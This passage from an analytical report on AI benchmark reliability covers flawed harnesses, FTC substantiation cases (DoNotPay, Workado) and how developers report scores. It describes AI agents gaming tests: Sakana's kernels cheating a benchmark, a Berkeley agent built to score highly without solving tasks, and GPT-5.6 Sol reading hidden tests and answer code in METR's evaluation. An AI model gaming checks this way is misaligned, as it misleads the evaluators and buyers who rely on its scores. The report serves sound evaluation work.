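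The floor would not have caught every kernel that cheated. When Hari and colleagues applied it to their own agents, it seldom flagged anything, because most cheating kernels didn't run faster than the hardware physically allows. A kernel can skip a tenth of the work and still take longer than the floor. On very small tasks, the chip may spend more time starting the kernel than running it, so even an empty kernel could have a plausible time. The Stanford lab found dozens of tasks small enough for start-up time to distort the results, and enlarged them.

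Sakana could also have tested a kernel that does nothing, like the do-nothing agent on τ-bench. If leftover memory was the problem, this test would have revealed it in minutes, and filling the memory with wrong numbers before each run would have fixed it.

Varying the inputs exposes another kind of false speed-up. KernelBench tested each kernel on one input size, whereas robust-kbench uses several sizes and starting values. Some of the newer agent's kernels were slower on sizes that weren't used during the search, so even a genuine speed-up may hold only under the conditions in which the agent found it.

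Someone then has to inspect every high-scoring output, as the Stanford lab recommends, because new tricks keep appearing after people fix the old ones. For Sakana, the natural place to start was the handful of kernels behind its headline claim. Language models can help, but not reliably. The three that Lange and colleagues tuned to spot faulty kernels were right 73 to 82% of the time on small sets of examples. Telling the agent not to cheat is even less reliable. When Hari and colleagues did so, the number of flagged attempts fell in two set-ups and rose in two others, once from 50 to 95.

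Hari and colleagues knew about Sakana's mistake, so they looked for kernels with the same problem before publishing. They reported a 2.85-times speedup for one of Nvidia's agents. Without any filtering, the figure would have been 5.34 times.

### Full marks without solving a task

Other harnesses were as flawed as Sakana's. In 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, led by the doctoral student Hao Wang, built an agent solely to exploit weaknesses in benchmarks. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that the agent solved none of the tasks in eight prominent agent benchmarks but scored 100% on five, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld, which tests desktop computer use.

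The Princeton team had to hide the answers to the GAIA benchmark from its agents. A 98% score on GAIA isn't enough for a buyer to conclude that an agent is good at research.

The result shows what kinds of cheating the benchmarks would fail to detect, not that published scores are fake. This agent was designed to cheat, and most developers don't design agents to do that, but other agents do sometimes find ways to cheat by themselves. Buntz cites a 2025 METR finding that on certain research tasks where a model could see the scoring program, it tried to manipulate the score in every run. The Berkeley study had not yet been peer reviewed, and Buntz's account appeared in the trade press, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

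In Mayo's terms, a benchmark that an agent can pass without doing any of the work is not a severe test unless someone rules out that the agent passed that way. Publishing the transcripts with the score would let outsiders check for this. A developer can also test the harness with an agent designed to exploit it before trusting the results.

### Evidence first, in law

In the United States, advertising law requires companies to have evidence for objective claims before publishing them. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, treats an objective claim in an advert as implying that the advertiser has a reasonable basis for it. A company that lacks this basis when it publishes the claim has broken the law, even if nobody has shown that the claim is false. Lawyers call this the substantiation rule, and the Commission set it out in a 1984 policy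 statement.

If the advert itself mentions evidence, as in "tests prove", the company must have at least the evidence it mentions. Otherwise the amount depends on six factors:

- the type of claim
- the type of product
- the harm if the claim is false
- the benefit to consumers if it is true
- the cost of developing the evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

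The factors can conflict. If the shop's claim about refunds is false, some customers lose €40 for a while and have to complain. The same claim about an agent that adjusts insulin doses would need far stronger support, because the harm is greater and medical experts expect more. But the low cost of testing is a reason to expect more evidence from the shop. An advertiser doesn't need evidence that would take decades to collect, but the shop can run 200 trials for a few hundred dollars.

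Experts' expectations may matter most for agents, because agents have no long tradition of testing. In 2023, a company might have gone unchallenged if it counted a customer as served whenever its agent reported success. Researchers have since measured how often such reports are false, so a competent expert would probably now expect the company to check the database.

Suppose the shop advertises in March, without a test, that its agent gets nine in ten refunds right. The Commission starts asking questions, and in June the shop runs a sound test in which the agent gets 95% right. The claim was true all along, but the shop still broke the rule in March, and the June test cannot replace the evidence it lacked then. The policy statement lets the Commission consider the June test when deciding whether to bring a case, whether the shop's evidence in March was adequate, and what order to impose.

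The rule concerns the shop's conduct, and in March the shop was risking its customers' money on a claim it had no sound evidence for. This may seem harsh to anyone who agrees with Keynes that it doesn't matter whether a hypothesis came before or after the evidence. But if later evidence could excuse the violation, a company could publish whatever it liked, test only when someone complained, and keep its earnings whenever the claim turned out to be true. The shop would also be choosing its tasks and grader in June while facing a lawsuit, when its choices are unlikely to be neutral.

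The rule applies only to the claim, so a company can build for two years without testing, as long as it has the evidence before it advertises.

### DoNotPay and Workado

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to an online service that it promoted as "the world's first robot lawyer". Customers could use it to draft legal documents, among other things. In a complaint announced in September 2024, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal output. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 to settle, and the final order of early 2025 bars it from claiming that its service performs as well as a professional unless it has evidence.

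This is the first kind of failure, a claim with no relevant test. The company may well have had other figures, such as the number of documents produced or of satisfied customers, but the word "lawyer" implies a comparison with lawyers, and those figures can't support it. A fairly cheap test would be to collect 60 real requests, have both the service and a lawyer answer them, and ask other lawyers to grade the answers without knowing who wrote which. By the formula for trials without a failure, 60 sound documents in a row would support a serious-error rate below 5%. The company could advertise that result, though it wouldn't necessarily show that the service is as good as a lawyer.

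Workado sold a detector meant to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. The company advertised 98% accuracy, a claim similar in form to many made about agents, though the detector isn't one. According to the Commission's 2025 complaint, independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text. Workado had told customers that it developed the detector with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the Commission alleged that the model's training suited it only to academic writing. Workado also settled, and must now have reliable evidence before it makes such claims.

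If half of the texts in a test are by people and half by machines, tossing a coin gets 50% right. Workado's customers were therefore paying for a detector about as accurate as a coin toss, at least on ordinary text. Its mistake is closer to Sakana's than to DoNotPay's, because a detector can do well on academic abstracts and still be useless on blog posts. At the very least, Workado needed to say that the 98% applied to academic writing, and it needed a test to show that the figure was true even there.

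Testing the detector on just ten ordinary texts, such as blog posts, would almost certainly have shown Workado that 98% was wrong. A detector that is right 53% of the time gets about five out of ten right on average, and nine or more in fewer than 2% of such tests. The test would have taken about an hour, though finding the right number would have required many more texts.

Because both companies settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true. The rule covers commercial advertising to American consumers and probably doesn't apply to a research paper from a Japanese start-up, so Sakana was accountable to its readers instead.

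### The case for announcing early

The best argument for publishing before the evidence is complete is that readers may find errors the developer missed. Sakana's readers did so in two days, and the company suffered only embarrassment. The error also led to better tests. The Stanford lab thanks Sakana, METR, Nvidia and others for helping to reveal the limits of KernelBench, and robust-kbench might not exist if the first announcement had been correct. A company that waited until it was certain might have kept the same flaw in its harness for another year.

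Waiting for sound evidence also favours large companies. A start-up with five employees can't pay for thousands of trials, expert graders and an outside audit. If it can't make claims without them, buyers will hear only from companies that can afford them. Some of the start-up's claims will be true and useful, which is presumably why the Commission's factors include the benefit of a true claim and the cost of proving it.

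However, main_horse didn't need the words "10 to 100 times" to find the flaw. What made the check possible was that Sakana had released its kernels. DoNotPay's customers had no comparable way to grade the company's legal work, so an early announcement there exposed the public to the risk without recruiting anyone to reduce it. Publishing the materials early and publishing a confident claim early are separate decisions, and nearly all the benefit comes from the first. (A bold number probably did attract more people to test the kernels than a modest one would have, which counts for something.)

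Corrections also tend to spread less widely than claims. The web address of Sakana's original announcement now leads to the abstract of *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, which doesn't mention the earlier claim. Someone who follows an old link learns that existing benchmarks have loopholes, but not that the company had been misled by one. When Hari and colleagues downloaded the kernel collection in March 2026, they still had to filter it themselves, and for five tasks they found no kernel they could accept.

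A developer with incomplete evidence can publish it as provisional, but the limits have to be in the same sentence as the number. Adding "preliminary" in a footnote is not enough, because the Commission judges an advert by the overall impression it gives, and so do most readers. A small company can also limit its claim to what it tested. "Our agent handled 29 of 30 sample refunds correctly, and we have not tried it on gift cards" is easy to support and more useful to a buyer than an unsupported claim of 98%.

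Sakana could have written on 20 February that its typical speed-up was 1.34 times, that it had already caught the agent cheating once, and that it wanted help checking the few kernels that seemed to run more than 50 times faster. Readers would have had the same files to test, and when they found the flaw, the company would have had no reason to apologise.

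## Changing the measure after the result: correction or excuse

Sakana repaired its harness after publishing its results, which was better than leaving the flaw in place. People often find errors in a test only when a result looks odd. But a team that dislikes its score can search the test for reasons to change it, and it will usually find some. The refund shop with a score of 75% might notice that the payment server had failed, that the gift-card tasks were unfair and that the grader was too strict about rounding. A buyer therefore needs a way to tell a repair from an excuse.

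Four checks help:

- People can see the error without knowing which system gains from fixing it.
- The developer applies the change to every system it compares.
- The developer publishes the old score as well as the new one.
- The developer looks for errors among the successes as well as the failures.

Teams probably neglect the transcripts of successful runs most often, because people usually open a transcript to find out why a run failed.

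### Looking for errors only among the failures

Suppose the shop runs one trial on each of 100 tasks, and 70 pass. But the grader failed six refunds that the agent handled correctly and passed five tasks that the agent got wrong.

| What the shop checks | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 70% |
| Only the failures | 70 + 6 | 76% |
| Only the successes | 70 − 5 | 65% |
| Both | 70 + 6 − 5 | 71% |

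If the shop checks only the failures, all six of its corrections are right, but 76% is still five points too high, even if it publishes the six transcripts and both scores. A competitor whose agent really gets 74% of the tasks right would drop to second place behind a worse agent. This can happen without bad faith, because the decision to look for errors can depend on the score, like the choices in Gelman and Loken's "forking paths".

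Reading 70 successful transcripts takes more than twice as long as reading 30 failed ones, so the shop may prefer to read a random sample. A sample of 20 would miss all five undeserved passes about 18% of the time, so a clean sample of that size is only mildly reassuring. If the shop found two in the 20, it would estimate seven in the 70 and put the corrected score at about 69%.

Two mechanical tests can catch some errors before anyone reads a transcript. A known correct solution should pass, and an agent that does nothing should fail. *Veritas* (2026) applied both tests to Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line technical tasks, and to a related set of scientific tasks. On 22 of the 66 Terminal-Bench tasks, the benchmark's own solution failed its own tests. The researchers attributed these failures to their set-up and excluded those tasks, along with 11 that gave no verdict or wouldn't build.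 An agent that did nothing failed all 72 remaining tasks across the two sets. τ²-bench did worse, since on 24 of its airline tasks, as on some in the original τ-bench, the grader gives a correct run and an idle one the same result.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

Arithmetic alone can expose some errors. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench task in which a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. Those flights cost $402 and $306. The agent took all the right actions, left the database in the right state and answered $708. The grader failed it because the answer key gave $1,628, a total that included the flights the customer had just cancelled.

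Anyone can check that $402 and $306 add up to $708 without knowing which company built the agent. Once the answer key is corrected, every agent should be regraded against it, so that those that answered $708 pass and those that answered $1,628 fail.

Cuadron and colleagues, a team at Amazon, found such faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26 for their main results, but also compared their agents' results on the full and cleaned sets. On the cleaned set, accuracy rose significantly for all the agents, and predictability and safety improved for nearly all of them. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

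It makes sense that predictability would improve. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on each of ten tasks and gets nine right, but four of the nine are marked wrong because of a bad answer key. The agent is perfectly calibrated, yet the record shows 90% confidence and 50% success. Removing an impossible task, however, can lower an agent's average consistency, because failing every time counts as consistent.

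This correction does well on most of the checks. Rabanser and colleagues used another team's list of faulty tasks, dropped the same tasks for all 15 models and showed what difference it made. The change raised accuracy more than consistency, which suits their argument that reliability lags behind accuracy, but they couldn't have picked the tasks for that purpose.

Successes are the weak spot because an agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing. The do-nothing agent passes 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%). If none of those 19 were among the 24 that Cuadron and colleagues rejected, the agent would pass 19 of the remaining 26, or 73%. If all of them were, it would pass none. A task that calls for a refusal can be sound and still have this loophole. Zhu and colleagues found a similar loophole in tasks where the grader looks for a short piece of text such as "4". An agent can pass those by sending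 the customer all the data it has.

Kirgis and colleagues found 25 faulty airline tasks themselves, then compared their list with the Amazon team's and with the judgements of two language models. They told the models to stop unless the benchmark had marked the run as a failure. This kind of automated check can find bad tasks quickly, but it will never find a pass that an agent didn't earn, because it only examines failed runs.

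### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent gets a description of the problem and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to repair the code. Hidden tests check whether the repair works. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 problems and remove the bad ones.

OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any they flagged. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. In 26, they checked for features that the problem description didn't mention.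 The other seven had assorted faults.

One of the overly strict tests imports a function called `get_annotation`. The problem description doesn't mention that name, so an agent that fixes the bug but gives the function a different name fails. In another case, the original programmers had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three even though the description covers only one.

OpenAI stood to gain from retiring this benchmark, since Anthropic's models had led it for most of its history. That is a good reason to inspect the evidence closely, but the `get_annotation` test would be just as wrong if OpenAI's models had led.

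The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones that a model often failed. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the faulty share of the whole benchmark would be 16.4%. As agents improve, faulty tests account for a larger share of their remaining failures, even though the tests haven't changed. In the shop's example, the grader wrongly caused six of the 30 failures. If a later agent really fails only four tasks but the grader still rejects six good refunds, the agent will have ten recorded failures, and an audit of them would find 60% undeserved.

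Faulty tests also limit the highest possible score, which would be 83.6% if no agent could pass the 82 problems. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the tests may have contributed to this slowdown as much as the models did.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from the software's release notes. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or distinctive details of the description for at least some problems, which means they had been trained on those problems.

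OpenAI checked successes for memorised answers, but it did not audit whether the repairs that passed were correct. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains why they might not be. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original programmers changed when they fixed the bug, so a repair can break something those files don't cover and still pass.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) appeared fifteen days after OpenAI's announcement. METR asked people who maintain such projects whether they would accept repairs that had passed the benchmark's tests. It counted every repair that had failed the tests as one they would reject, which, as METR acknowledges, assumes that the tests never reject good work. Because OpenAI's audit could only justify raising scores to account for faulty tests, and METR's could only justify lowering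 them, neither provides a corrected score.

METR also changed the standard, since a maintainer may reject a repair that works. To account for this, METR had the maintainers review the original human repairs too, which gives readers a baseline for how strict the maintainers were.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) checked all 500 problems for overly demanding tests, not just the hard ones OpenAI had selected. It flagged 117 (23%), including 13% of the problems that annotators thought would take under 15 minutes and 58% of those they thought would take over an hour. When the researchers regraded repairs to the flagged problems, 72% got a different verdict, compared with 32% in a control group. A good part of the change may therefore come from the regrading itself, and a developer who reported only the 72% would exaggerate the harm the tests had done.

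Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* mentions an earlier estimate that 5 to 10% of the problems contained errors. Dropping a benchmark, as OpenAI did, avoids choosing among these estimates. It also leaves no new score to compare with the old one, so buyers have to rely on whatever benchmark the developer uses next.

### The replacement

OpenAI turned to SWE-Bench Pro and advised other developers to do the same. It later audited that benchmark too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a better procedure than the one in its earlier audit. This time OpenAI set out to check both that failures reflected real limits and that successes reflected complete solutions, so it counted a test as faulty if an incomplete fix could pass it. An automated process judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault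 in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the automated process. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks by then. If 30% of the tasks were broken, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the faults may still have allowed a correct solution to pass, but some of the passes must be suspect. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied answers from the projects' histories.

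The company Datacurve measured both kinds of error. ProPakistani's *New benchmark ends competition among leading AI models* (2026) reports that Datacurve took 30 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, collected three attempts from each of ten model set-ups and had a language model judge the results. The benchmark's tests had wrongly rejected 24% and wrongly accepted 8.5%. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* puts the wrong verdicts at about a third of all trials, so the two percentages are probably shares of the total. If so, correcting only the wrong rejections would raise the average score by 24 points, and correcting both kinds of error would raise it by 15.5.

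Someone else needs to confirm these exact numbers, because Datacurve makes a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, for which it reports error rates of 1.1% and 0.3%, and because a language model did the judging. But the company checked for errors in both directions, and correcting for both still favours the agents in this case.

### When the test and the agent both have a point

The loophole Claude Opus 4.5 found in the τ²-bench flight task is harder to classify. Anthropic says it served the user better than the expected answer. If so, the grader may have been wrong to fail the model.

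Suppose the refund agent notices that the shop will exchange Mara's cracked €40 kettle for a €60 model for free, and that she can then return the new one for cash. Mara would gain €20 and call that excellent service, but the shop would want the agent to fail. An airline might feel the same way about a loophole in its fare rules.

NIST's standard is what the evaluator intended, and by that standard the run used an unintended loophole and should not count as an ordinary success. Anthropic presents the same sort of behaviour as evidence that fixed tests can't keep up with inventive models. Both can be accurate. People who distrust each other's companies will agree that 402 plus 306 is 708, but they may well disagree about whether an agent should exploit a policy for a customer. The task's writers therefore have to decide whom the agent is supposed to serve.

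If the writers decide in favour of the passenger, they should recheck every model's attempts at that task. NIST warns that crediting loopholes penalises models that keep to what the evaluator wanted, and some of those models may have found the loophole and not used it. The writers should also ask whether they would have endorsed the loophole before they saw it work, since this could be criteria drift. Anthropic used the episode to illustrate a limit of testing and didn't claim a higher score because of it.

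### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Sometimes a test has no clear error, but the evaluator still has to choose between rules. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model can complete half the time. Task length is how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results (METR, 2026).

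| How METR counted attempts in which the model cheated | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

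The scoring of a few attempts can change the result substantially. Suppose a model honestly completes three of ten 20-hour tasks, fails three and cheats on the other four. If METR counts the cheating as failure, the success rate is 30% and the horizon must be shorter than 20 hours. If it leaves those attempts out, the rate is 50% and the horizon is 20 hours. If it counts them as successes, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer. METR's suite has few tasks of that length to steady the estimate. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer.

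METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which is the most defensible choice. A model that copies an answer hasn't shown that it could have worked the answer out, and the rule gives developers no reason to tolerate cheating. But the model might have been able to do some of the tasks it cheated on honestly, so the 11.3-hour figure could be too low.

Leaving out the attempts where the model cheated avoids guessing what it would have done otherwise. The shop also left out its broken trials, but its payment server failed regardless of how hard the refund was. A model may cheat mainly on tasks it can't do honestly, in which case the remaining attempts are on unusually easy tasks. Excluding Sol's cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than a year of continuous work.

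Counting cheating as success would suit someone, such as a security team, who wants to know whether a model can get past a check by any means. It's a poor way to estimate programming ability, and it puts models that don't cheat at a disadvantage.

METR's usual method favours 11.3 hours, but METR declined to call any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged instead, from other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and from the long-term trend, that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication. METR says that the review was for confidential material and did not change its conclusions.)

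Publishing all three figures was right, because the choice between them also affects how Sol compares with its rivals. METR had earlier put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Sol is below that figure if cheating counts as failure and far above it if cheating counts as success.

A fair comparison requires applying one rule to every model, but the rule will lower some models' scores much more than others'. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, that range from an 11% chance of cheating for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. Under METR's standard rule, a model that cheats often loses more, and it should. But part of the difference between models may come from the evaluator's wording. METR believes that prompts and task instructions influence how often models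 cheat, and one of CheatBench's researchers says that a line such as "Do your own work" can sometimes prevent it. An evaluator who adds that line halfway through a comparison has changed the test for the models tested afterwards.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out what the goal is. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the non-profit behind the benchmark published two headline scores for it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another. (ARC Prize calls them harnesses.)

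The Standard scaffold gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these features keep the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condense long conversations instead of cutting them off.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
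|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Each headline score is the best of six, and the scores come from different effort settings. ARC Prize's policy is to run each test once, so the difference between 98.6% and 99.9% could easily be luck. The columns differ by at least 35 points at every setting, which is too much to dismiss as luck.

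OpenAI preferred the higher figure. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said the model had reached the benchmark's ceiling with 99.9%. ARC Prize uses the Standard scaffold to compare companies' models on equal terms, and it thinks a future system with general intelligence should cope with that minimal interface. It said it was not claiming Astra was such a system.

The argument for the other scaffold began after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the official test and OpenAI's staff looked into the result. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official scaffold threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. On the public games, Sol scored 13.3% with the official scaffold and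 38.3% once OpenAI changed both settings. OpenAI said that ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, already worked that way.

OpenAI looked for a problem with the test setup because its score was low, but the problem it found exists no matter who gains from fixing it. A model that forgets its reasoning after each move is at a disadvantage against the people ARC Prize compares it with, who remember theirs. OpenAI also published both scores, but it didn't give competitors' models the same help. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, a score from the official scaffold and a different set of games. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a scaffold built by Nvidia also took Opus 5 from 30.2% to completing every level.

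François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted much of OpenAI's case but rejected scaffolds built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, even if they differ between companies, as long as the developer reports them and the cost. He admitted that this could make comparisons uneven. It also makes them harder to check, because ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that OpenAI's software preserves. If two companies' models score differently, the cause could be the model or the memory software.

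The order of events favours OpenAI on Astra. OpenAI had argued for the two settings in July, five weeks before Astra's scores came out, and ARC Prize ran the tests itself. OpenAI may already have had some idea how Astra would do, but the 99.9% did not come from a rule invented to rescue that model.

All 12 of Astra's runs also exceeded the $10,000-per-run cap in ARC Prize's testing policy, costing from about $17,000 to nearly $50,000. If ARC Prize held other models to the cap, Astra had an advantage over them with either scaffold. But the higher-scoring set-up cost less for its best result ($18,817) than the Standard set-up did for its best ($26,098).

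The clearest mistake came afterwards, when news outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web, which had made this comparison in its own launch coverage, later pointed out that the two scores came from different scaffolds. On the same scaffold, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a large improvement. A customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's memory features has good reason to care about the 99.9%, but needs to see how a competitor's model scores with the competitor's own features before deciding which to buy.

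## What developers' reports disclose and how their grounds shift

Readers could interpret Astra's two scores because ARC Prize named the scaffold behind each. If it had published only the numbers, outsiders couldn't have known whether the higher score came from a better model or better memory software. Published details also limit what a developer can claim later. If the refund shop's March report defines success as passing all four trials, a careful reader will notice when the June report counts a single pass as success.

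Developers of large models publish such details mainly in system cards, also called model cards or model reports. A system card describes the tests of a new model and the developer's reasons for releasing it. Some cards run to more than 150 pages and still omit information readers need.

### Settings that move a score

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* uses GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, as one of its examples. The wording of the instructions differs among four popular software packages for running it, and so does the default temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. When Epoch AI varied the wording and the temperature for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%.

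The differences between prompts, which spanned six points, weren't statistically significant, and Epoch AI saw about as much variation when it repeated the test with the same setup. With 198 questions, a score near 77% has a standard error of about three points. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gave the range without this caveat, so its readers may well have concluded that a cleverly worded prompt can raise a score by six points. A developer could still gain a few points by running the test several times and publishing the best run, so a report needs to give the number of runs as well as the prompt.

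The scaffold matters much more. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The best published score on that benchmark rose only six points in the six months before OpenAI abandoned it. A developer who changed the scaffold between two reports without mentioning it could therefore use the same model and still report a gain equal to about a year of progress at that rate.

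Open models also score differently depending on which company runs them. According to The Decoder, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond through the best providers in Epoch AI's test and less than 40% through the worst. Some providers cut answers short or rejected requests, and for this experiment Epoch AI counted an answer as wrong if the errors continued after several retries. The low scores therefore reflect the providers' service more than the model. A competitor who tested GLM-4.6 through one of the worst providers could unintentionally publish an unfair comparison.

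Some reports disclose missing test results in enough detail for readers to allow for them. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure trouble. Because OpenAI disclosed the omission, readers can work out that a model that passed 70% of those 477 would score between about 67% and 71% on all 500, depending on the missing 23.

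A stated rule can also lead a developer to report a lower score in its main table. In its card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says that the results in this table come from runs at maximum reasoning effort unless it notes otherwise. On MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, the model scored 59.5% at maximum effort, behind both Claude Opus 4.5 (62.3%) and GPT-5.2 (60.6%). One effort setting lower, it scored 62.7%, which would have put it first. Anthropic kept the 59.5% in the table and gave the 62.7% in a footnote. Without the rule, it could have reported only the higher score, and outsiders would not have known about the lower one.

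### Scores that nobody publishes

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors type in a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that the Arena let some companies test several private versions of a model at once and publish only the score they liked. For January to March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

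To measure how much a company could gain from this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other companies' models or versions ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

The gap between the identical copies is due to chance, and each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The best of 27 equally good models would score about 20 points too high on average if their scores had the same margin of error, by the calculation used earlier for the ten variants of an agent's instructions.

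The study's simulations suggest a bigger effect but are harder to rely on. Singh and colleagues put the gain at about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. The simulated versions also differed in real quality, so part of the gain came from finding a better model. That is good for users if the company then releases that model, but the Arena didn't guarantee that it would.

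Several members of the team work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, and they disclose this. They accept that private testing has legitimate uses. They propose publishing every score permanently and limiting the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. Publication matters more than the limit, because a buyer who knows that a score is the best of 27 can discount it.

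### Reports that come late or leave out results

A full report may appear too late to help anyone decide whether a release is safe. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6, it promised to publish its assessment of the model's sabotage risk shortly afterwards. Customers were already using the model by the time Anthropic linked to the finished assessment in a system card note dated 10 February 2026.

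Even a report published on launch day can come weeks after the developer's staff start using the model. Anthropic gave its employees an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour internal review, and published the system card in April. If a model can damage the systems it works on, that risk begins with internal use. The card gives the date of internal release, so readers can see the delay.

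Early versions of a report can also contain mistakes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 at first stated that the company had trained the model only on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a predecessor of the benchmark on which Astra got its two scores. The training data had also included the public test puzzles. Anthropic corrected the statement in a dated list of changes and replaced a chart of public test scores with scores on puzzles the model had not trained on. Readers who saved the first chart can learn from the list that its scores are less trustworthy.

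Other reports name a test but omit the result. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Google did this repeatedly in its brief report on Gemini 3 Pro, and that Anthropic did it in several places too, despite writing 150 pages. Developers sometimes have a good reason, since a detailed account of a model's help with a dangerous virus could itself be dangerous. That reason doesn't apply to the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest or how much access they had to the model, which *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out.

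### Anthropic's findings on automated research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules that ties safeguards to thresholds for dangerous abilities. One threshold concerns models that could take over AI research. High scores are useful in advertising, but low scores are more convenient for the company here because a model that crosses the threshold brings it extra duties. In the system cards it published between November 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic did not find that any model had crossed this threshold.

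| Model and date of card | Main grounds |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Test scores only just reached the limits; none of 18 staff thought the model could replace a junior researcher |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | None of 16 staff thought so, after five had reconsidered their answers |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Unusually large gains had causes other than AI speeding up research |
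| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | No advance on Anthropic's most capable model |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Research ability comparable to Claude Mythos 5; not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Well below Anthropic's researchers; speeds up research in line with the trend; METR's findings agree |

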